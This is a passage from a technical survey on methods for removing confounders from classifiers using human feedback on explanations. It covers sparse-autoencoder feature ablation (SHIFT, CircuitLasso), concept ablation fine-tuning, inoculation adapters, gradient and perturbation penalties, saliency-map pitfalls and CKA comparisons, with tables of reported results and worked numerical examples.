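Deleting the names prevented many false alarms but also made the classifier miss more hate speech, because a group name is often part of what makes a post hateful. The stronger SOC penalty prevented as many false alarms and lowered F1 by about one point, compared with four for deleting the names. These are averages over ten runs, and F1 typically varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the same penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% and left F1 almost unchanged.

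The correction also changed which words had the highest SOC scores. "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20. But "stayed" and "ought" also rose into the top 20, and they are no better as evidence of hate speech than a group name. The comparison lacks a control that penalizes unrelated words, the kind of control that undermined the results for HINT.

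A word list works only if someone can name the words that reveal the confounder. A biography reveals a person's gender through names, pronouns and many weaker hints, and deleting all of them would leave little text. More recent methods look for the confounder in the language model's activations instead.

### Switching off irrelevant features

Someone has to suspect a confounder and collect examples of it before fitting a concept activation vector. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, in which a person instead goes through a list of the features a classifier uses and judges each one.

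The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations x of a language model as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction in the activations, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in the current text. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given word. This tends to produce features that people can interpret, such as one that responds only to female pronouns, whereas single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x.

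SHIFT has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the features with the largest effects.
2. A person examines the texts that activate each of these features most strongly and the words that it makes more likely, then decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, the developer retrains the classifier on the same confounded data.

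Testing every feature separately in step 1 would take too long. The simplest shortcut estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each feature's strength by the gradient of the loss with respect to that strength. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, which gave more accurate estimates.

The researchers tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and there were no male nurses or female professors to give extra weight to. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Step 1 found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant.

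The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives, in per cent, the accuracy in predicting profession, the share of predictions that matched the person's gender (50 is ideal) and the worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
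| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The figures in the top row imply that the uncorrected classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, it matched the overall accuracy of the reference model trained on balanced data and was three points below that model in worst-group accuracy.

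Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as using gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to gender predictions on the balanced data. Neurons worked poorly in place of features. Almost none were interpretable, so the researchers gave up on judging them by hand, and they could not find a set that worked well even with the balanced data.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a confounder without knowing beforehand what it is. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the people judging the features had introduced the gender confounder themselves, so they knew what it was. SHIFT also leaves the remainder, ε(x), untouched. It accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect it for traces of gender.

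### Larger models need the retraining step

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the biography experiment with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Each table cell shows the accuracy for profession, then the worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
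| SHIFT | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores a correction by how much it closes the accuracy gap between the uncorrected classifier and one trained on balanced data. Switching off the features closed 86% of the gap on Pythia-70M but only 13% and 25% on the two Gemma models. Retraining then closed almost all of the remaining gap.

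The linear example with a core weight v and a confounder weight w suggests why. While gender explains the labels, training does little to strengthen the classifier's weights on features of the profession. Removing gender then leaves the classifier with too little evidence to identify the profession, and retraining strengthens those weights. The results on the Gemma models fit this account. Even without retraining, their gender scores fell to 52% and 53%, so the classifiers had mostly stopped following gender, but they often got the profession wrong.

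Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, replaces step 1 with a regression that predicts the label from the features and pushes most coefficients to zero. A person then looks for gender among the features with the largest coefficients. On the 9-billion-weight model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds of computation instead of 908, with 59 features selected instead of 71. These times exclude the human work, which likely takes longer than either calculation.

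### Language models as judges

A person can examine 70 features, but some methods produce thousands. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the last four layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, into 4,096 components and describes each one with five concepts. To make a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds less dependent on the background, the researchers used the language model GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations. A program then switched off every component rated 3 or more. A person still decides that backgrounds should not matter, but the language model's ratings determine which components are switched off.

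*SAEBench* selects features automatically without a language model. It uses a linear probe for the unwanted property and selects the features that contribute most to the probe's output. The selected features matched the intended concepts, according to both human evaluators and a language model. Using a probe avoids the cost and possible biases of a language model judge, but training one for gender requires gender labels, which SHIFT does not need.

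*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) also uses a language model to decide which features are irrelevant. The paper's classifiers read hospital discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Possible confounders include templates, separators and the marks left by removing patients' names. In each of three runs per feature, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly to judge whether it was an artefact and whether it was related to mortality. A program then subtracted the feature from the activations during fine-tuning only if all three runs classified it as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality.

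The three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact in 88% to 93% of cases. This measures how consistent the judge is, but the judge could make the same mistake three times, and no clinician checked its decisions. Such mistakes could matter because features linked to documentation or hospital workflow may also carry valid clinical information, as Mu and Chen note.

The main results compare eight corrected classifiers with versions fine-tuned without the correction. AUC rose in five cases, by up to 0.026, and fell by about 0.003 in the other three. The largest gain was from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the text worked almost as well in that case, reaching 0.855, but deletion reduced AUC on three of the four base networks. In a separate test, removing artefact features improved performance, while removing the same number of mortality features reduced it. Removing random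 features would have been a more informative control, since removing valid evidence should reduce performance whatever the reason for the improvement.

The training and test notes also come from the same hospital and share its templates, so these results can't show whether the correction made the classifiers rely less on those templates.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, also intervenes during training. Mu and Chen describe it as using sparse autoencoder features to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias. At each training step, CAFT uses the same kind of projection as P-ClArC to remove the directions that represent the unwanted concept from the language model's activations.

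In the forward pass, which computes the output, the projection hides the concept from the later layers, so using the concept can't reduce the loss. In the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the concept. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the direction from the earlier two-neuron example, a gradient of (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The gradient at that layer therefore does nothing to strengthen or weaken the concept. This protection works only if all the directions that matter have been found.

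*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested CAFT against other methods on nine tasks. In each task, the training answers combined a trait the model should learn with one it should not. In one, the answers were harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French, but training on harmful advice about one subject can make a language model give harmful answers on many others. As with the professors and nurses, nothing in the data separates the two traits.

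Two rival methods do the opposite of CAFT and supply the unwanted trait during training. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the trait, and preventative steering adds a direction for the trait to the activations. The developer removes the instruction or direction before deployment. If the instruction or direction already leads the model to produce the harmful content in the training answers, learning to produce it without that help does little to lower the training loss.

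Riché and colleagues' own method follows the same logic with two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a language model. They train the first adapter to produce the unwanted trait and freeze it. They then train the second on the task with the first still attached, and discard the first afterwards.

On average, CAFT was worse than inoculation prompting, preventative steering or the adapters at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. It did particularly badly on a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, where the unwanted trait was sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong. Only the adapters reduced it at all. CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting on the three tasks where a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait.

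This ranking is tentative because the results differed a lot between tasks, the confidence intervals on the averages were wide, and the researchers who implemented CAFT were proposing a competing method. In controls for their own method, replacing the frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size removed the benefit. An adapter for an unrelated trait had some effect but suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the right one, so most of the improvement depended on the content of the feedback.

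This kind of separation worked even in a task where a cipher had shifted every letter of the French training answers, so they contained no ordinary French words. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, because no instruction could make the original model write in a cipher it hadn't learned.

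### Explanations as something to predict

A person can also use a sentence to explain a label, and a network can learn to predict that sentence along with its normal output. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They trained agents, networks that choose actions to earn rewards, to pick the odd one out of several objects in a simulated room.

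In one experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so any one of these was enough to find it. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained only on rewards tended to choose the object with the unique colour.

Other agents had an additional output that predicted an explanation word by word, and a loss penalized them for giving the correct words a low probability. A program wrote the explanations, which mentioned only one property, for instance that the chosen object was right because it was the only square one. In the test, these agents chose the object that was unique in the explained property more than 85% of the time, whether that property was colour, shape or texture. They did not need explanations during the test, because they had only learned to predict them and had never received them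 as input.

Unlike training with an explanation penalty, this training had no loss term that discouraged the agents from using colour, and the reward was the same whichever property they used. But the agents use the same internal memory to predict explanations and choose actions. An agent that has to predict "the only square one" must represent which object has a unique shape, and it can then use this information to choose an object with little further learning. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute the effect to changes in the agents' representations.

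Their other experiments suggest that the content of the explanations matters. On a harder version of the task that had no confounding, agents that had to reconstruct the whole image performed worse than agents that predicted explanations, even though an image contains more information. Giving agents the explanations as input also worked less well than having them predict the explanations.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the confounded experiment with agents that learned by imitating an expert's recorded actions. These agents also followed the explained property, so the effect does not depend on learning by trial and error. This setting is closer to how language models learn, since they are trained to continue existing text, which often contains explanations.

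The same study tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, on a text version of a related task. The model had to experiment to find out which property earned the reward, then use it to choose an object. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two, and the test rewarded a third property. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new property only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Because the prompt did not change the model's weights, the experiment tested whether explanations help a model extend a strategy from a few examples, not whether they can correct a confounder it has already learned.

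## Can a model satisfy the feedback and still use the confounder?

It can, and a single function is enough to show how. Suppose that a classifier has only one input, a confounder s that is −1 for one class and +1 for the other in every training example. The classifier converts this score into a probability:

5 · tanh(5s)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and flattens at both ends. The score is therefore almost exactly −5 at s = −1 and +5 at s = +1, which gives probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%. The prediction depends entirely on the confounder, but the slope of the score at both training values is only about 0.005.

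The linear score 5s gives the same two probabilities with a slope of 5. The RRR loss squares the slope, so its penalty per example is about 24λ₁ for the linear score and 0.00002λ₁ for the curved one. Even with λ₁ = 1000, the curved score adds only 0.02 to the loss.

Training can push a network towards such a curve. If the score is 5 · tanh(ks), its slope at the training values is 2.1 for k = 1, 0.7 for k = 2 and 0.005 for k = 5. Once k exceeds about 0.8, raising it further lowers both the label loss and the gradient penalty. Of the three terms in the RRR loss, only weight decay discourages a larger k, because a steep curve needs large weights.

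### Why local penalties need smoothing

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a similar result for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a whole function to the data. Each input has a length scale, the distance over which the output can change noticeably. Their model has a core feature x₁ and a confounder x₂, and they require the slope along x₂ to be zero at every training example. Changing the confounder by δ can still change the output f:

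f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Here Θ means "of the order of", and α/β is the expected value of 1 divided by the squared length scale. The right-hand side is small only if α/β is small, which requires a long length scale and so a very smooth function. A neural network has no separate length scale for the confounder. Weight decay smooths the network's function in every direction, which also makes it harder for the network to learn from the core feature.

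In one example, a small network had to classify points by their horizontal position and ignore their vertical position. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical near every training point but curved elsewhere, so the network still used vertical position away from the training points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

### Training over a range of values

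Instead of penalising the slope, Heo and colleagues alter the marked pixels and require the correct label throughout. Their loss is

L = L_label(x) + μ · max L_label(x + ε·m)

where m is the mask and the maximum covers every change ε of at most κ per pixel. For the tanh classifier, κ = 2 allows a change from s = +1 to s = −1, which raises the label loss from 0.007 to 5. With κ = 0.5, the score only falls from 5.0 to 4.9. The range therefore has to be wide enough to reach the confounder's other values.

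Finding the exact maximum loss takes too much computation, so the paper uses three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst change in small steps. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through the network to get limits on the output scores that hold for every allowed change. IBP works best on networks with only a few layers.

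A second theorem shows why this approach needs less smoothing. It limits the confounder's effect to 2C(α/β)δ_max f_max, where δ_max is the largest possible change in x₂ and f_max is the largest output. C is the greatest distance, measured along the confounder, from any possible input to the nearest input with a low loss. If training achieves a low loss over the whole range, C is zero and the confounder has no effect, however large α/β is.

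The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In this version of the decoy digits, a coloured half-image beside the digit reveals the label. In the plant task, the confounder is the background behind a leaf. The researchers replaced this background with a uniform colour in the test images. The skin photographs are the ISIC images with coloured patches.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
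|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and RRR | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the digits, neither approach worked well alone, but the combinations almost solved the task. Altering pixels is less effective when many of them carry the confounder. One linear example has D confounding inputs, each equal to the label, and one core input whose noise has variance 1/K. Averaging over random changes gives the core input a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight falls from 0.91 with one confounding input to 0.1 with 90.

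The gradients on the training images may explain why the methods complement each other. The typical gradient on the coloured half was 0.0023 with RRR and 6.7 with IBP, but it was 0.26 with RRR and 0.05 with IBP relative to the gradient on the digit. RRR weakened the network's response to the whole image, while IBP shifted the response towards the digit without removing the response to the colour.

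*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) penalises the largest gradient within a range around each training example. For the tanh classifier at s = 1, widening the range to 0.5 raises the largest slope it covers from 0.005 to 0.66, and widening it to 1 raises that slope to 25. On the version of Decoy MNIST with corner squares, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with RRR, 88.1% with IBP and RRR together, and 94.7% with the new penalty calculated from interval bounds. Averaging the gradient over a little random noise gave 85.3%, no better than RRR.

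In Ghitu and colleagues' skin-lesion experiments, the RRR penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. They conclude that the network had become insensitive to both the patches and the lesions. The approximations in their own method, as the paper writes them, measure how much the gradient changes within the range. That change is zero for the linear score 5s, so these terms alone would not penalise a classifier that uses the confounder linearly.

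### Maps and predictions can change separately

The tanh classifier's explanation shows no sign of the confounder, but its prediction still depends on it. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) looked for such mismatches in networks trained on chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the confounder was the collection the X-ray came from. Of the training patients with the condition, 90% came from the PadChest collection and 10% from the NIH, and the test set reversed these shares. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was the direction of the X-ray beam.

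RRR and a related method, GradMask, penalised gradients outside a mask marking the relevant area. ActDiff trained the network to have similar activations for an image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Another network was trained only on the shuffled copies. The table gives the AUC and the overlap between the mask and the strongest parts of the input-gradient map, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

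| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Trained and tested without the correlation | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, choosing between GradMask and ActDiff by their maps would have meant picking the worse predictor. GradMask had the best maps of the corrected networks but ranked patients no better than chance. ActDiff predicted much better, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the mask than the uncorrected network's did.

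Viviano and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A pattern learned inside the relevant area can also occur outside it, so the map may highlight both. The confounder may also lie inside the mask, as the beam direction does. On synthetic pictures where the confounder was a small box in a corner, better maps did accompany better predictions. The X-ray datasets were small and the shifts between training and test were large, so the result may not hold everywhere. Overlap also measures whether a map highlights the expected region, not whether it avoids the confounder.

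The choice of explanation method matters too. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, corrected networks on Decoy MNIST with one method and examined them with others. The table shows the percentage of the decoy square that remained active in each type of map, and the test accuracy. RRR-G penalises Grad-CAM maps, and RBR uses influence functions.

| Map | No correction | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | RRR and RRR-G | All three |
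|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Each correction mainly reduced activity on the square in the type of map it penalised or in closely related types. Combining penalties reduced it in more types of map but did not raise accuracy above that of the best single method. Friedrich and colleagues took the remaining activity as evidence that the networks still used the square. This is doubtful for RRR, because a network trained with it was as accurate as one trained without squares. Much of the remaining activity in the LIME maps may therefore come from LIME itself rather than from the network. A model can rely on a confounder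 that its map doesn't highlight, or rely on it less than the map suggests.

### Four measures on the same networks

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured these effects separately. They pasted Fashion-MNIST clothes onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of animals and vehicles, and added one of three confounders:

- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper left corner.
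- **Background:** the class of the photograph behind the item.
- **Colour cast:** a tint over the whole image.

The confounder matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The experiments used a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned vision transformer, a newer network that divides an image into small blocks. A mask of the item served as the human feedback.

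The training objectives came from a method that Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, developed for visual question answering. Two of them use the mask to make new training images, and two constrain the explanation:

- **Foreground-only training** also requires the right label when a uniform average colour replaces everything except the item.
- **Uncertainty** requires equal probabilities for all classes when a circle hides the item.
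- **Invariance** penalises the share of the input gradient that lies outside the item.
- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the gradient map and the mask.

They tested each objective alone and all four together, then compared every network with an uncorrected one on four measures. Robustness is accuracy when the confounder is random. Reliance is accuracy on pictures of the item alone minus accuracy on pictures of the confounder alone. Agreement is the share of a map's total score that falls on the item. Fidelity is how well a map identifies the pixels that affect the prediction, whether or not those pixels should matter.

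Foreground-only training improved robustness the most, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. The two explanation penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they raised agreement by up to 14 points. They improved gradient-based maps more than maps from methods that hide parts of the image, as in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues.

These gains are somewhat inflated for all the methods, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each coefficient by accuracy on test images with a random confounder. The gains were largest when the confounder matched the class in 95% of the images, and were not noteworthy on data without a confounder. Corrected networks often did worse on test images with the original correlation, where using the confounder still helps.

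Foreground-only training also produced the clearest shift in reliance towards the item, especially for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Part of this shift may reflect practice, since the reliance test shows items on the same uniform colour the network saw in training. The improvement in robustness is stronger evidence because the robustness test used images with ordinary backgrounds.

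The uncertainty objective rarely improved robustness. It sometimes reduced accuracy on the confounder alone, but it often reduced accuracy on the item alone too. Combining all four objectives was not reliably better than using the best one. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the objectives interfere with each other, though they reused the coefficients chosen for each objective separately instead of tuning them for the combination. The transformer was already more accurate without correction, so it had less to gain, but the overall pattern was the same.

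### Why colour casts resisted correction

Cutting an ankle boot out of its image removes the patch and the background but leaves the boot's tint, so foreground-only training adds another image in which colour predicts the class. The explanation penalties have the same weakness here as with the coloured digits, because a network can get the tint from the boot's pixels, which the mask does not mark as irrelevant.

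Penalising gradients over a wider range would not solve this problem. For colour casts, the explanation penalties came closer to foreground-only training, but all the gains were small and inconsistent.

### Why fidelity could fall

Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity with the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS). A program replaces pixels in steps, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records whether the prediction stays the same. It then repeats the process from the lowest-ranked pixels. With n steps,

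DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after step i when the highest-ranked pixels go first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-ranked pixels going first. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight.

An uncorrected network might use only the patch, and a map might rank the patch first. If each of 20 steps replaces 5% of the pixels in that order, the first step removes the patch and changes the prediction. In the opposite order, the prediction doesn't change until the last step. The score is about 5.5, the highest possible, because the map correctly identifies the confounder.

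Suppose that a corrected network uses the whole boot and can still recognise it after a quarter of the image's pixels, all from the boot, are removed. The prediction then stays the same through the first five steps in both orders, and DDS falls to about 1.8 even if the map is accurate. So the score can fall because the network now uses a larger and more redundant feature.

With strongly correlated backgrounds, foreground-only training improved robustness and reliance in the ResNet18, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With strongly correlated patches, the combined objectives improved robustness, reliance and agreement, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the item more than it shifted the network's behaviour. Both explanations are possible, and DDS alone cannot distinguish between them.

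### When explanation penalties do help

In the *VisFIS* experiments, constraining explanations improved accuracy as well as changing the maps. Ying and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with exact marks for the objects relevant to each question. The common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. Accuracy on the shifted test was 36.8% without feedback, 40.9% with foreground-only training and 41.6% with alignment alone. Combining all the objectives raised accuracy to 43.8%, but it fell to 33.3% when random marks replaced the real ones. Unlike in the HINT experiments, the improvement depended on the content of the feedback.

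They also examined four million predictions to see whether answers were more often correct when maps agreed with human marks. When a map was faithful to the network, the answer was right about 90% of the time if the map agreed closely with the marks, and about 12.5% of the time if it disagreed strongly. For unfaithful maps, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the map is faithful, though this doesn't prove that better maps cause better answers.

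The quality of the mask also matters, because a person's outline of an object may not match the evidence needed for the task. Dembinsky and colleagues contrast such outlines with work by Talies and colleagues on locating the tip of a crack, where the target explanation comes from the physical stress field around the tip. They conclude that explanation penalties can be useful when the target has this kind of causal basis. A mask of the square in the decoy data also has a causal basis, since the experimenter put the square there and knows that it has no effect on the item's class.

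### Tests that can show a real change

We know how the tanh classifier depends on the confounder, so it provides a simple check of the tests. Here are the results at s = +1.

| Test | Result | Reveals the confounder? |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Slope of 0.005 | No |
| Gradient averaged over random noise (standard deviation 0.15) | Slope of 0.014 | No |
| Integrated gradients, starting from s = 0 | Contribution of 5.0 to the score | Yes |
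| Replacing s with 0 | Probability falls from 99.3% to 50% | Yes |
| Changing s to −1 | Probability falls from 99.3% to 0.7% | Yes |
| Interval bounds for s between −1 and +1 | Score can range from −5 to +5 | Yes |

The tests that work all compare the output at values of the confounder that are far apart. For images, the most direct test is to change only the confounder and count how often the prediction changes. On the decoy data, a tester can repaint the square in every shade, including shades that never occurred in training. Interval bounds can cover a range of shades at once, but they overestimate the possible effect, so wide bounds do not prove that a network uses the square.

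Changing the confounder tests whether the network responds to it, but a network that gives every image the same label would also pass this test. Measuring accuracy on images with a random confounder, separately for each group, rules this out. Testing with the core feature alone and with the confounder alone can show which of the two the predictions depend on. Both of these accuracies should be reported, because the difference between them can rise even when the network has become worse at recognising the item.

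To show that the human feedback caused the improvement, testers also need the control with meaningless marks. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Shrestha and colleagues, found that random marks worked about as well as human ones, even when the random marks changed in every pass through the data.

Tests on confounded data can't replace a test in which the correlation changes. Ying and colleagues measured how well many networks answered from the relevant image regions alone, ignored changes elsewhere and became uncertain when the relevant regions were missing. Adding these three measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve predictions of accuracy on the shifted test (the correlation was 0.85 with them and 0.86 without). However, the shift concerned the link between questions and common answers, not image regions,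 so the measures might be more useful when the confounder is itself a region. All of these tests examine inputs and outputs, so a network could pass them while its inner layers still encode the confounder.

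## Do the corrected representations resemble those learned from unconfounded data?

Researchers can check whether a corrected network's inner layers still encode the confounder by comparing the network with a reference model trained on unconfounded data. The comparison is easy for a linear classifier because each weight belongs to a known feature.

Teso and Kersting made this comparison on the small colour images where either the corners or the top row reveals the class. Each feature recorded whether two particular pixels had the same colour, so each rule corresponds to an ideal list of weights. They used least squares to split the weights w that a classifier had learned into three parts:

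w = α₀w₀* + α₁w₁* + residual

Here w₀* is the ideal list for the corner rule and w₁* is the ideal list for the top-row rule. The coefficients α₀ and α₁ measure how much of each rule the classifier contains, and the residual is what is left over. For example, with three features and ideal lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), learned weights of (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) would give α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.3. The classifier would mostly follow the corner rule but still contain some of the top-row rule.

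By this measure, counterexamples clearly steered only the classifier that pushes most weights to zero. Without them, this classifier favoured the top-row rule because that rule involves fewer pairs of pixels. Even in the simplest case, whether the corrected weights resemble the ideal ones depends on the type of model as well as the feedback.

Researchers compare deep networks by their activations because comparing them weight by weight means little. Deep networks have no ideal list of weights, and two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can compute the same feature in different neurons or spread it over several.

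### Probes, sensitivity and CKA

If a linear probe can predict the shade of the corner square from one layer's activations, a weighted sum of those activations is enough to recover the shade, but the later layers may not use that information.

The probe needs images in which the confounder varies independently of the label. For example, if there are two classes and two shades, and the shade matches the class in 95% of the images, a probe could predict the shade with 95% accuracy by recognising the clothing, even in a layer that holds no information about the square.

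RR-ClArC penalises the output's sensitivity along a concept direction, which measures whether the output depends on the confounder. This sensitivity is a gradient, so it describes only the effect of small changes in the activations, except at the last layer, where the class scores are weighted sums of the activations and the gradient is the same everywhere.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the table for another network and the same images. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons. After subtracting the mean from every column, the linear version of CKA is

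CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is large if a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other rise and fall together across the images. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged. So does rotating them, which means that a feature counts the same whether one neuron holds it or several share it.

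### A worked example

Suppose a core feature c and a confounder s vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One layer of a corrected network holds them in two neurons, (c, s), but the network outputs only c. The same layer of a reference model has one neuron, which holds c, and the model also outputs c.

The corrected network and the reference model make the same prediction on every image, and both have zero sensitivity to s. However, a probe can recover s perfectly from the corrected network's layer, while it does no better than chance on the reference model's layer.

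Dividing each matrix product by the number of images makes XᵀX a 2×2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √2. YᵀY is 1. YᵀX is (1, 0), with a squared norm of 1, because the reference neuron varies with c and not with s. The CKA score is therefore 1/√2, or 0.71.

On a test set in which s always equals c, all four entries of XᵀX are 1, so its norm is 2. YᵀX is (1, 1), with a squared norm of 2. The CKA between the same two networks is therefore 2/(2 × 1) = 1, although neither network has changed. A probe also fails to distinguish them, because c predicts s perfectly on this test set.

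If the correlation between c and s is ρ, CKA is √((1 + ρ²)/2). When a two-valued confounder matches a balanced two-class label in 95% of images, their correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 0.95. CKA computed on held-out images from a confounded source would therefore miss most of the difference between the representations.

### What a similarity score can miss

CKA gives the most weight to the features that vary most, whether or not the output uses them. The table compares three networks with the reference model, which represents only c, on images where c and s are independent. The feature u, such as lighting, is harmless and unrelated to c or s.

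| The layer holds | The output is | Can a probe recover s? | CKA with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and s | c | Yes | 0.71 |
| c and u | c | No | 0.71 |
| c and 0.3s | s | Yes | 0.996 |

The network in the bottom row has by far the highest CKA score, even though it classifies by the confounder alone. The confounder varies too little in this network to affect CKA much, but later layers can recover its full value just by multiplying it by 3.3. The network in the middle row does not represent the confounder at all, yet it scores no better than the one above it.

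A low score may also result from different random starting weights alone. If one reference model holds (c, u) and another holds (c, z), where z is a second harmless feature, their CKA is 0.5. A corrected network holding (c, s) also scores 0.5 against either of them, so a probe is needed to show that its second feature is the confounder. A useful comparison therefore needs several reference models, whose scores against each other provide a baseline, as well as probes and sensitivity measurements alongside CKA.

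### Why a network keeps a confounder it no longer needs

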